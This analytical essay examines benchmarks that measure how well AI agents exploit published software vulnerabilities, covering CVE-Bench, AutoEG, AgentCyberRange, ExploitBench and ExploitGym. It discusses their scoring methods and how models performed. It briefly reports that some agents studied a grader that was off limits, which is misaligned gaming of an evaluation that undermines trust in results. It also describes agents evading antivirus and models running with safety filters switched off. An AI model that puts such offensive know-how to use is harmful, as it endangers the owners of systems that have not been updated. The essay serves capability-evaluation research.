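The scores are less exact than the formula suggests. When the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had pairs of its own specialists score the same flaws independently, they chose identical ratings for only 8 of 69. Different ratings can produce the same score, so the pairs probably agreed on the final score more often. Still, judging that an attacker can change data as well as read it moves a flaw from 7.5 to 9.1. Two similar SQL injection flaws could easily fall on opposite sides of the cutoff because different people scored them.

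Critical flaws' share of the catalogue has roughly halved as the number of entries has grown, according to *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) by the security company Trend Micro. A test limited to flaws scored 9.0 or higher therefore draws on a smaller share of published entries than it did in 2024.

### From one entry to one test

CVE-2024-4223 is a flaw in Tutor LMS, an add-on for running online courses on WordPress websites. The add-on failed to check permissions in several places, so people without an account could add, change or delete data. Zhu and colleagues use it to show how they turned a catalogue entry into a test.

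Besides meeting the criteria for severity score and publication date, each entry had to involve a web application that was free, open source and not dependent on one platform, such as Windows. Flaws that could not be reproduced were dropped, which left 40 entries.

Open-source software is practical because anyone can obtain an old version and run it. However, the rule excludes most commercial products, including the firewalls and other network equipment from firms such as Cisco and Fortinet that Garrity describes as highly targeted. The benchmark looks more realistic in its coverage of content management systems such as WordPress, which feature in 12 of its 40 cases and accounted for a third of the flaws that VulnCheck newly recorded as exploited in the first half of 2026.

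The researchers then rebuilt the vulnerable version in isolated containers. For flaws that need a victim, they simulated the victim's behaviour too.

Next, they confirmed that the flaw was real by exploiting it, using a published working example as a guide if there was one and otherwise working from the description and the fix. For Tutor LMS, they saw from the fix where the missing check belonged and wrote an exploit that deleted records from the database. At 5 to 24 hours per case, the full set of 40 would have taken 200 to 960 hours.

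Evaluators can't safely skip this step by downloading an exploit, because many exploits posted online are worthless. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how VulnCheck's researchers review public exploit code. When they reject a repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, the most common reason is that it contains no exploit. Fake exploits written by AI have also become common for flaws that attract a lot of attention.

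Finally, the researchers added the objectives and the grader. WordPress has user logins and a separate database, so all eight objectives were possible. Only 24 of the 40 applications have both, so agents have fewer ways to succeed in some tests than in others. To detect changes to the data, the grader computes a checksum, a short value calculated from the contents of the table that holds the site's posts. According to their conference slides, Zhu and colleagues had an expert check every task.

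Dropping the flaws that nobody could reproduce probably makes the benchmark somewhat easier than a random sample of critical flaws, since the dropped flaws were too hard for human experts or needed an unusual set-up.

### Ready-made environments and crash reports

Yang and colleagues avoided much of the rebuilding work by taking their 104 entries from Vulhub, a public collection of ready-made vulnerable environments. Vulhub mainly covers well-known flaws in widely used software. Their cases include the 2013 Nginx flaw and a 2025 flaw in Apache Tomcat, another web server.

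Attackers can find unusually good information about these flaws. Yang and colleagues sorted their cases by the kind of information available, and only 5 of the 104 had just a prose description. The other 99 came with at least part of an attack, such as an example request or code. The paper cites an earlier study that found public exploits for only 3,164 of 75,807 vulnerabilities, or about 4%. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that success on these cases is weak evidence of success on more obscure flaws.

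*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) built a much larger set of 898 cases, many of them starting from crash reports. Its main source for ordinary programs is OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that repeatedly feeds unusual input to open-source software until something breaks. Each OSS-Fuzz case comes with the input that triggers the flaw and the fix. The researchers added flaws from OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. People had found these flaws in other ways, such as by reading the code. They had no triggering input, so the researchers had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, write one for each and checked the results by hand.

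The two sources supplied 520 cases from 161 projects. The remaining 378 come from the Linux kernel and V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

To use the crash reports, the researchers rebuilt every program without OSS-Fuzz's diagnostic checks, which stop a program at the first memory error and would stop an exploit too. They also left out script interpreters that already let their input run commands, because an agent could have succeeded there without exploiting anything.

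*ExploitGym* confirms that every flaw can be triggered, but not that every flaw can be exploited. A crash shows that a program handles memory badly, but it is much harder to establish whether an attacker can use this to run their own code, and in some cases it may be impossible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not have a working exploit for every task. A person could complete any task in *CVE-Bench*, but a model that fails a task in *ExploitGym* may have attempted something impossible, so the maximum possible score on *ExploitGym* is unknown.

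The choice of source also affects which attack categories are covered. The criteria for the 520 ordinary programs do not include a CVSS score, so no 9.0 cutoff favours certain outcomes. But every case in *ExploitGym* has the same objective, to run unauthorised code, so it gives detailed information about that category and none about SQL injection or read-only flaws.

### What publication gives defenders and attackers

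Evaluators can build these test cases only because someone published the flaws. A catalogue entry also helps people who run the affected software, since it shows which update to install, but attackers can use the same entry against anyone who hasn't installed it.

The fix for a flaw may be more useful to an attacker than the catalogue entry, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows roughly where the flaw was. Zhu and colleagues located the Tutor LMS flaw from its fix for a legitimate purpose, but a criminal could do the same. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, Google's threat analysts think that attackers may now be using AI to compare versions and read announcements, and that this may be why they are exploiting recently published flaws so quickly.

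VulnCheck's data also suggests that attackers are getting faster. Garrity reports that, among flaws that attackers eventually used, the median time from an entry's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. For 23% of these flaws, the evidence dated from the day of publication or earlier. Those attackers didn't need the entry, though defenders still needed it to learn of the flaw and install a fix.

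Secrecy would therefore protect the shop only from attackers who hadn't found the flaw themselves, and it would leave the owner with no reason to update. The benchmarks probably add little to the risk. Every flaw in *ExploitGym*, for example, already had a fix before the researchers included it. But a fix helps only the people who install it, and Yang and colleagues cite research in which 81.5% of software projects relied on outdated components.

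### The 2026 figures

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports two counts of CVE entries for 2026. VulnCheck counted 100,222 on 13 November, and CVE.ICU, a site that tracks the list, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Both counts were well above a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 for the full year, which APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) described.

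An entry records that somebody found and reported a flaw, which may have been there for a decade, so a doubling of entries in a year does not mean that software has become twice as flawed. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the volume to people searching for flaws with AI, according to Cornelißen. Part of the longer-term growth comes from more organisations being allowed to issue CVE numbers, according to the tracking site Zero Day Clock.

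VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws. For the first half of 2026, Garrity divided the 495 flaws that VulnCheck newly recorded as exploited, whatever their age, by the number of entries published in the same six months. The result does not show the chance that attackers will use any given flaw, because some of the 495 were old and many of the new entries had been public for only a few weeks. Zero Day Clock does not divide the two counts, largely because the change in who can issue catalogue numbers affects only one of them.

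A cleaner measure is the share of a single year's entries that attackers have exploited. By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited about 1% of the entries published that year, according to VulnCheck (2026). That share will rise as attackers exploit more of them.

Both measures suggest that attackers use only a small fraction of published flaws, at least at first. A model that can exploit a thousand catalogue entries won't necessarily cause a thousand attacks. So far, flaws found with AI don't seem unusually attractive to attackers either. Garrity found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 of these flaws, or 1.3%.

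The figures don't show that the other 98% or so are safe. VulnCheck can count only the attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Many flaws may also go unused because writing an exploit takes skilled work and easier targets are available. If so, an AI model that writes exploits cheaply could change which flaws attackers find worthwhile. Data from a period when few criminals had such models can't rule this out, and Garrity says it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up with publication.

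The percentage can also stay low while the number of attacks grows, since 1.4% of 100,000 entries is twice as many as 1.4% of 50,000. The evidence on whether the number is growing is mixed. Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as the comparison figures for 2024 and 2025. Greig reports that Google's analysts, who use a much narrower count, found 141 flaws that were both published and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate in Google's count therefore rose by about two thirds.

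Given the low rate of exploitation, a test set chosen by severity alone probably contains many flaws that no criminal has exploited. Choosing from lists of known exploited vulnerabilities would bring the test closer to real attacks, but people write more about these flaws, so a model's training data is more likely to include instructions for exploiting them.

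## Experiments on web applications, scored by attack category

Researchers have had AI agents attack about 250 web application flaws, most of them from public catalogues. Published success rates range from 3% to 90%. This variation depends much more on what the evaluators counted as success and on the software around the model than on the attack categories, which account for very little of it.

### CVE-Bench in 2025

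Zhu and colleagues ran the November 2024 version of GPT-4o in three harnesses. Cy-Agent, which came from the Cybench puzzles, repeatedly chooses an action, runs it and notes the result. In T-Agent, a supervisor assigns work to specialised agents, including a SQL injection team that the researchers equipped with an automatic SQL injection program. AutoGPT is a general-purpose harness in which the model criticises its own reasoning before planning the next step. Each harness attempted the applications five times, both with and without a description of the flaw, and any of the eight outcomes counted as success.

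The abstract reports success of up to 13%, or five of the 40 applications, but doesn't specify the condition. In the June 2025 version, the introduction gives 13% for the one-day condition, while the results section and the conclusion give 13% for the zero-day condition and 25% for the one-day condition. The introduction probably wasn't updated from an earlier version, so the figures in the results section and the conclusion are the ones to use. The introduction's figure of 2.5% for Cy-Agent, or one of the 40 applications, may be out of date for the same reason.

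T-Agent was presumably the harness that scored 25%. AutoGPT scored higher without the description than with it, and no harness scored above 13% without it, so AutoGPT can't have reached 25% with it. Cy-Agent scored much lower than both.

The agents' outcomes depended heavily on their tools. Reading the database made up 68% of T-Agent's successes in the zero-day condition and 30% in the one-day condition, but none of AutoGPT's in either. Both agents used the same model, so the harness must explain the difference, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the SQL injection program.

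AutoGPT scored zero for database access, but it did exploit SQL injection in a payroll application. It found the flaw in the login form and used it to log in as administrator. Because the breakdown is by outcome, this attack counts as an administrator login and not as database access.

The published flaw in that application was elsewhere. According to the researchers, agents often focused too much on the login form. This worked when the form was weak, but otherwise the agents ran out of rounds before looking at the rest of the site. They made other avoidable mistakes too. In a billing system, T-Agent's program had already confirmed a flaw when the supervisor told the team to continue by hand. Twelve attempts failed before the team went back to the program, which then extracted the whole database. Some agents wasted rounds studying the grader, although the rules put it off limits.

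Attempts cost $0.60 to $1.70 each on average. Five T-Agent attempts at each of the 40 applications would have cost about $340, or $34 for each of the ten applications it broke into when given a description. Even a 25% success rate could therefore be useful to a criminal who doesn't care which site they get into.

### Where CVE-Bench stands now

By early 2026, the best models were scoring close to the maximum on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report released with the model in February 2026, gives it a score of 90%, against 87% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. Both scores are for a single attempt in the zero-day condition, without access to the application's source code. The 13% from 2025 was for five attempts, so comparing it with the 90% understates the improvement.

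OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble moving the others to its own systems. If GPT-5.3-Codex had failed all six missing tasks, it would still have scored about 76%. The gap of three percentage points between the two models is less reliable, because each model made 102 attempts, three per task, and the gap amounts to about three of them.

Scores have barely moved since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, describes that model as slightly above earlier ones, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, from July, reports another slight improvement. With scores already above 90%, the test can no longer distinguish strong models from each other. OpenAI's security experts consider the flaws "relatively straightforward", and the company now uses the test mainly to check whether a model succeeds consistently. It also cautions that a test of web applications alone is a limited measure of overall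 cyber risk.

Factors other than the model may explain part of the rise from 13% to 90%. OpenAI says the task involves many commands over a long period, which suggests a larger budget than the 30 rounds allowed in 2025. The training data of newer models may also include descriptions of the flaws, all of which became public in May and June 2024. The benchmark's makers keep their own exploits private to prevent this, according to Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*, but they can't withdraw the catalogue entries or the exploits that other people have posted.

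OpenAI gives one overall score for each model, with no breakdown by outcome. A score of 90% could come mostly from stealing databases or mostly from crashing websites, which have very different consequences for a site's owner.

### What AutoEG asked the models to do

For each task in *AutoEG*, Yang and colleagues give the attacker the address of an application, a known flaw in it, and one of 29 attack objectives. The attacker also receives the flaw's catalogue description and the contents of the pages linked from it, but no source code. This generous one-day condition tests whether a model can turn published information into a working attack, without requiring it to find the flaw.

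The researchers gave all 660 tasks to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's Qwen-Plus. They ran each model on every task three times in each of seven set-ups, including their own system, for a total of 55,440 runs.

In the simplest set-up, direct prompting, the model receives the information and writes an exploit. If the exploit fails, the model can revise it within a limit of three tries. The researchers' own system splits the same work into stages and checks the result of each stage before going on. Three other set-ups are hacking agents that other groups had published, and the remaining two are versions of those agents limited to three tries.

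### How AutoEG calculates its success rate

The success rate for any set of flaws C is the number of objectives achieved divided by the number of objectives set:

Success rate (C) = Σ objectives achieved for each flaw in C ÷ Σ objectives set for each flaw in C

Suppose the online shop has three flaws, and a model attacks all of them once.

| Flaw | Objectives set | Objectives achieved |
|---|---|---|
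| Upload page accepts dangerous files | 6 | 6 |
| Search box allows SQL injection | 2 | 1 |
| Login page can be bypassed | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 7 |

The success rate is 7 ÷ 9, or 78%. The upload page affects this rate most because it accounts for two thirds of the objectives. If each flaw counted equally, the rate would be the average of 100%, 50% and 0%, which is 50%. If a flaw counted as a success when it gave the model at least one outcome, which is closer to the *CVE-Bench* method, the rate would be two out of three, or 67%. The same results can produce all three rates, so a success rate from *AutoEG* can't be compared directly with one from *CVE-Bench*.

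Yang and colleagues calculate the rate for each category by applying the same formula to that category alone, then averaging over the three runs.

### Results by category

The table shows the success rates, in percent, with direct prompting and then with the full system. It also lists the number of flaws for the smallest categories and for sensitive information.

| Category | Qwen-Plus | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.7 |
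|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information (24 flaws) | 21 → 75 | 23 → 80 | 10 → 90 | 13 → 70 |
| Remote command execution | 15 → 81 | 11 → 82 | 3 → 78 | 10 → 65 |
| Arbitrary file write | 13 → 93 | 7 → 75 | 7 → 93 | 9 → 80 |
| Privilege escalation | 20 → 88 | 10 → 94 | 10 → 94 | 10 → 58 |
| Webshell (5 flaws) | 13 → 94 | 50 → 80 | 0 → 57 | 25 → 60 |
| SQL injection (8 flaws) | 19 → 97 | 19 → 76 | 6 → 83 | 6 → 76 |
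| Miscellaneous (4 flaws) | 13 → 92 | 0 → 67 | 13 → 83 | 0 → 75 |
| Overall | 16 → 87 | 15 → 80 | 7 → 88 | 11 → 72 |

The full system did better in every category with every model. Overall success rose from between 7% and 16% to between 72% and 88%.

These models date from August 2024 to April 2025 and were already old when the paper came out in April 2026, so the table is a poor guide to what current models can do. It is much more useful for showing how much software can raise a given model's success rate, since each cell compares a model with itself. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest overall score with direct prompting and the highest with the full system. An evaluator who used only direct prompting would have ranked it as the least dangerous of the four models.

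Differences in how the systems were tested may explain part of the gap. Yang and colleagues say the limit of three tries was the same for every system, but their own system gets three tries at each step. Its successful privilege escalation attacks took 3.6 rounds on average, more than direct prompting could use in total. The published agents may also have been at a disadvantage. One of them, PentestGPT, is designed for a person to run its suggestions and report back, but the researchers replaced that person with another agent.

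Extra tries alone don't seem to explain a gap this large. VulnBot, the best of the published agents on average, reached only 27% to 37% overall success even when it could keep trying until it stopped on its own, and it needed about 35 rounds per success. With three tries, it reached 3% to 5%. When Yang and colleagues removed the first stage of their own system, overall success fell to between 39% and 60%. Without another pair of components, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both fell to 14%, which for GPT-4o is about the same as direct prompting.

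Claude 3.7 came last with the full system mainly because it often refused to do part of the work, according to the researchers. Once it got past that part, it performed about as well as the other models.

The full system succeeded on 92% of tasks involving the five flaws documented only in prose, without an example of an attack, compared with 77% to 82% for the other groups. This is surprising because one would expect flaws without an example to be the hardest. Five flaws are far too few to show that examples don't help the attacker, but the result is some evidence that the system doesn't merely copy attacks others have already written.

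An attacker can succeed with a mediocre model if the software around it is good and the target hasn't been updated. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V3, so its developer can't take this ability back. It is less clear how much the same software would add to a model from late 2026. Newer models are better at checking their own work, and I expect the gain to shrink as they take over what the software used to do for them.

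### AgentCyberRange: finding the flaws first

*AgentCyberRange*, from June 2026, used newer models and gave them much less help. It has 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, including WordPress and the online shop software PrestaShop. Of these, 56 were already public and 18 were true zero-days, which the researchers reported to the developers before using them. The researchers planted the other 36 where an agent can reach them only by exploring. In WordPress, for example, they removed a safety check from a function in the administration area, so the agent has to get into that area and find the function before it can exploit the flaw.

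At the basic level, the agent gets only the application's address. It has 150 steps and two hours to find and exploit as many flaws as it can. Each application has about seven flaws, so the agent has roughly 20 steps per flaw.

The proof of success depends on the attack category. For SQL injection, the agent must read a random value that the evaluators placed in the database. For server-side request forgery, the agent must make the server contact a machine that the evaluators are watching. Unlike the grader in *CVE-Bench*, this one then checks that the agent attacked the right part of the application, so exploiting one SQL injection flaw earns no credit for another.

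*AgentCyberRange* gives no extra credit for reading or deleting files after a flaw has let the agent run commands. This rule prevents the double counting that affects *AutoEG*. It also means that the file-reading category in *AgentCyberRange* covers flaws that give an attacker little else, so its difficulty may differ from that of the sensitive information category in *AutoEG*.

The researchers tested six models from spring 2026, three times each. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the others ran in Claude Code or their developers' own coding agents. The table gives the percentage of the 110 flaws that each model exploited. The last two columns are averages over three runs in which the agent received hints.

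| Model | Average run, no hints | At least one of three runs, no hints | Told where the flaws are | Told where they are and their type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 32 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 26 | 21 | 24 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12 | 21 | 22 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 | 18 | 15 | 21 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

Results varied a lot from run to run. GPT-5.5 exploited 31 different flaws over its three runs without hints, but only 17 of them in more than one run.

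Agents failed mainly because they didn't explore enough. They stayed on the obvious pages and missed functions that a visitor reaches only after several actions. GPT-5.5 exploited 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. It was the only model that visibly used programs that search for hidden pages, which may have contributed to its lead.

The score counts only flaws on *AgentCyberRange*'s list, so it leaves out some of what the agents found. GPT-5.5 discovered a previously unreported arbitrary file write flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images with AI. The researchers confirmed that the flaw was real and that an attacker might be able to use it to take control of the service. The list includes only one arbitrary file write flaw.

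### Why one test gives 90% and the other 16%

GPT-5.5 scored slightly above 90% on *CVE-Bench* and 16% on *AgentCyberRange*, both times without being told about the flaws. Most of this difference probably comes from how the two tests are scored.

*CVE-Bench* passes an agent on an application once it achieves one outcome, while *AgentCyberRange* gives full marks only if the agent finds every flaw. An agent that exploited exactly one flaw in each of *AgentCyberRange*'s 15 applications would score 15 out of 110, or 14%, even though it had broken every application.

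GPT-5.5 exploited at least one listed flaw in 12 of the 15 applications (80%) over its three runs. That is not far from its result on *CVE-Bench*, but the comparison is rough because the 80% pools three runs and includes flaws less serious than the critical ones in *CVE-Bench*. For example, an agent gets credit for a weak password or a script that runs in a visitor's browser.

The count by application is closer to the risk that a site owner faces, because an intruder usually needs only one way in. The count by flaw is more useful to a company that wants an agent to find everything that needs fixing. The best model in the test missed more than four fifths of the listed flaws in an average run.

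### After the first break-in

*AgentCyberRange* also has eight simulated company networks, with 156 machines in total, where the agent has to break into one machine and then spread to others. GPT-5.5 completed an average of 32% of these tasks per run when given only the entry points, and 46% when also given details of the weaknesses. The other models completed 6% to 15% without those details. The Claude Opus 4.7 figure excludes 12 runs that ended in refusals.

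The agents were better at breaking into a machine than at using the access they gained. In one network, they were supposed to find passwords in a company wiki and use them to reach the company's source code. Agents got into the wiki's server but didn't search the wiki systematically, so they never found the passwords. They also set off decoy systems meant to catch intruders. But when antivirus software deleted a webshell, some agents altered it and quickly regained access.

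### Is any category consistently harder?

In *AutoEG*, each of the four models had a different weakest category when run with the full system: sensitive information for Qwen-Plus, miscellaneous objectives for GPT-4o, webshells for DeepSeek-V3 and privilege escalation for Claude 3.7. Privilege escalation was the strongest category for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

Averaged over the four models, webshells were the easiest category with direct prompting, at 22%, and the hardest with the full system, at 73%. This reversal is probably due to the category's small size. It has only five flaws, so a model that fails on one loses about a fifth of the score, and there is no obvious reason why careful staging should help less with webshells than with other categories. The miscellaneous category is even smaller, and SQL injection has only eight flaws, one of which appears to be misclassified.

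The evidence that remote command execution is hard is somewhat stronger. Models scored lower on it than they did overall in seven of the eight comparisons in the *AutoEG* table, though never by more than ten points. Yang and colleagues suggest that it is difficult to write code that is both correct and in exactly the form that the target accepts. The pattern was weaker when the three published agents could use their normal number of tries, with command execution below the overall score in only seven of 12 cases.

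Reading sensitive information looks easier than average, at least for simpler set-ups. With direct prompting and the three published agents, the score for this category was higher than the overall score in 14 of 16 cases. This may be because reading a file can take a single well-formed request, while other objectives require the attacker's code to run on the server. The advantage disappeared with the full system, which did about as well on most other categories.

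The choice of tool mattered more than any of this. VulnBot succeeded on 42% to 58% of SQL injection tasks, depending on the model, while PentestAgent, another published agent, succeeded on 0% to 13% with the same models. On webshell tasks, PentestAgent succeeded on 25% to 50% and VulnBot on 14% to 23%. T-Agent and AutoGPT differed in the same way on database access in *CVE-Bench*. A low score in one category may therefore mean only that the evaluator didn't supply the right program, which an attacker could easily add.

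*AgentCyberRange* doesn't give success rates by type of flaw, although GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of the 17 types. Its experiments with hints give indirect evidence of how much the type matters. When agents were told where the flaws were, the share they exploited in at least one of three runs rose by an average of 12 percentage points. Telling them the type as well added only three more. The hint about type might have helped more on its own, because an agent that knows where to look can often work out the type. Even so, these models seem to have had more trouble finding flaws than dealing with any particular type.

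## Experiments that score how far an exploit gets

An attack on a web application often takes only a step or two, so a list of outcomes describes it well enough. Attacks on browsers and operating systems usually take more steps. They tend to start from a bug in how a program handles memory, which the attacker has to turn into more and more control before gaining anything useful.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far an exploit gets by checking for 16 capabilities across five ascending levels. It covers 41 published flaws in Chrome's V8 engine.

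### What each rung means for risk

An attack on V8 typically begins when someone opens a web page that the attacker wrote. An exploit reaches the lowest level when the page makes V8 run the flawed code. This harms nobody, and a model that has seen the fix can usually tell which lines to target.

At the next level, the page triggers the flaw, often causing a crash. A crash is only an annoyance in a browser tab but can cause an outage in a program that serves customers. Many earlier tests stopped at this level. Lee and Brumley consider that a low bar because automatic tools like OSS-Fuzz also find crashes.

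The middle level is controlled reading and writing of memory inside V8's sandbox, an isolated area that holds the page's own data. An attacker who wrote the page gains little from that data, but can now control what the flaw does, which is much harder than causing a crash.

At the next level up, the attacker escapes the sandbox and can read or change any of the program's memory. This puts any secrets the program holds at risk, such as the contents of a page where the victim has logged in.

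The highest level is arbitrary code execution. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers, compares this to taking control of a whole browser tab. Chrome puts another barrier around each tab, so an attacker normally needs a further flaw to reach the rest of the computer. A real attacker also has to evade security software and make the exploit work on versions of the browser they haven't tested. *ExploitBench* measures neither, and Lee and Brumley warn against reading its scores as the success rate of real attacks.

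### ExploitBench in May 2026

The benchmark uses a generous one-day condition. The model gets V8's source code, a short description of the flaw and the fix, but no working exploit. V8's normal protections stay on. The model has 300 rounds of thinking and acting per attempt, and the results include whatever it achieved in any of three attempts.

A program does all the grading. To check whether a model can read memory, for example, it hides a random number that the exploit must return. The program repeats each check three times, each with a different memory layout, and the exploit has to pass every time. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on fixed memory addresses, and none earned credit by doing so.

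They tested eight publicly available models and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each rung. All nine models reached the flawed code on at least 38 of the flaws.

| Model | Triggers the flaw | Controls memory inside the sandbox | Gets out of the sandbox | Runs its own code | Average cost per attempt |
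|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

The ladder distinguishes Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often gained control inside the sandbox, from Haiku 4.5, which rarely caused even a crash. A pass/fail test would have scored all eight public models zero.

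Mythos Preview's 123 attempts cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for such a flaw against the current version of V8. The comparison is loose because the benchmark uses old versions, but it suggests that the model was already cheaper than the skilled labour it could replace.

The choice of harness mattered less here than in *AutoEG*. With Codex, GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw instead of none, at about a fifth of the cost per attempt. Reminders during the run to keep going or submit partial work helped GPT-5.5 control memory inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13. The same reminders cut Gemini's count from 16 to 8, partly because technical failures ended more of its runs early.

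The public models got furthest with flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact format for running programs inside web pages, but made almost no progress with flaws in the compiler that turns JavaScript into machine code. Mythos Preview fully exploited flaws of both types, so this difference between categories may also shrink as models improve.

Lee and Brumley doubt that more rounds would have helped the public models, because those models stalled at many different points rather than mainly at the 300-round limit. This argument is less convincing for Mythos Preview. When it escaped the sandbox, it took 206 rounds on average to do so, which left fewer than 100 for the rest of the exploit, so the limit probably prevented some successes.

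### How a model can score 32% and never run its own code

In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute ran *ExploitBench* on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 did not run its own code by exploiting any of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models did so for 20 of them on average.

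Kimi K3's 32% is the average share of the 16 capabilities that it demonstrated on each flaw, not the share of flaws it exploited. This average is the benchmark's usual headline score, which the research group Epoch AI also tracks. If a model exploits a flaw to run its own code, that flaw counts as 16 out of 16, because someone with that much control could also do everything lower on the scale.

A model's average score is a poor measure of how often it achieves a full exploit, as two hypothetical models show. Model C triggers every flaw in all the ways the grader checks but gets no further, so it earns 5 of the 16 capabilities on each flaw. Model D fully exploits nine flaws but only reaches the flawed code on the other 32.

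| | Flaws on which it runs its own code | Capabilities on each of the other flaws | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0 | 5 of 16 | 5 ÷ 16 = 31% |
| Model D | 9 | 2 of 16 | (9 + 32 × 2/16) ÷ 41 = 32% |

Model C could crash people's browsers, which is a nuisance, while Model D could take over a browser tab through about a fifth of the flaws. The number of flaws on which a model ran its own code is a better measure of risk than the average score, which indicates how close a weaker model is to doing so.

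Kimi K3's score of zero is only partly reassuring. A model that could fully exploit 7% of such flaws would still have about a 5% chance of scoring zero on 41 of them. A skilled person could also complete the model's partial exploits, since gaining control over memory inside the sandbox is already a good part of the work. Browser exploits are also only one route to harm, and the same model completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. According to CAISI, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. Moonshot planned to release the weights within days.

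### ExploitGym in May 2026

*ExploitGym* covers far more software but gives no credit for partial progress. It grew out of *CyberGym*, a 2025 benchmark of 1,507 cases that some of the same researchers built to test how well agents analyse known flaws, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). Each case in *ExploitGym* supplies an input that triggers a flaw, and the model has to turn that input into an exploit that retrieves a hidden flag. An AI judge then checks whether the exploit used the specified flaw.

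Evaluators can switch the usual defences on or off for each case. These include V8's sandbox and the random placement of programs in memory, which makes it harder for an attacker to know where anything is. In the main experiment, the defences were off and each model had one two-hour attempt per case. The researchers then repeated only the successful cases with the defences on.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) | Still successful with defences on |
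|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The kernel, the core of an operating system, was the hardest target. Mythos Preview exploited 6% of the kernel cases and GPT-5.5 exploited 11%. Kernel flaws are also among the most valuable to an attacker, because the kernel controls everything else on the machine. Mythos Preview exploited 21% of both the V8 cases and the ordinary programs, while GPT-5.5 exploited 15% of the V8 cases and 14% of the ordinary programs. For the strongest models, these rates don't support the researchers' description of V8 as substantially harder than ordinary programs.

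Defences blocked most of the exploits. Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and GPT-5.5 kept 18%, while four of the seven models lost all of theirs. These figures may be slightly too low, because the researchers did not retest the cases that had failed the first time, and some of those might have succeeded.

The totals also leave out exploits that worked through a different flaw from the one specified. Mythos Preview retrieved the flag in 226 cases and GPT-5.5 in 210, a much smaller gap than the one between their totals of 157 and 120. The flag counts are a better measure of danger, while the totals are more useful to a defender assessing how serious a particular flaw is.

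Mythos Preview was still working at the two-hour limit in 24% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 36%. In a separate experiment with a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview kept achieving new successes well after two hours, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

All of these results come from models with their filters off. When the researchers switched OpenAI's normal filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped it before its first action in 88% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest.

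With V8's defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 17 of 185 V8 flaws (9%) in *ExploitGym* and 18 of 41 (44%) in *ExploitBench*. *ExploitBench* allowed three attempts, which explains some of the difference, but the choice of flaws probably explains more. According to Cheng and colleagues, the 41 flaws in *ExploitBench* come from a public tracker of V8 exploits, so somebody had presumably shown that most of them were exploitable. There is no such evidence for many of the V8 flaws in *ExploitGym*.

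### GPT-6 Astra's three scores

News reports in September 2026 gave scores of 100%, 39.0% and 42.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, confirms all three, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the test sets. OpenAI ran the tests without the released product's safeguards.

| Test set | Cases | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | What counts |
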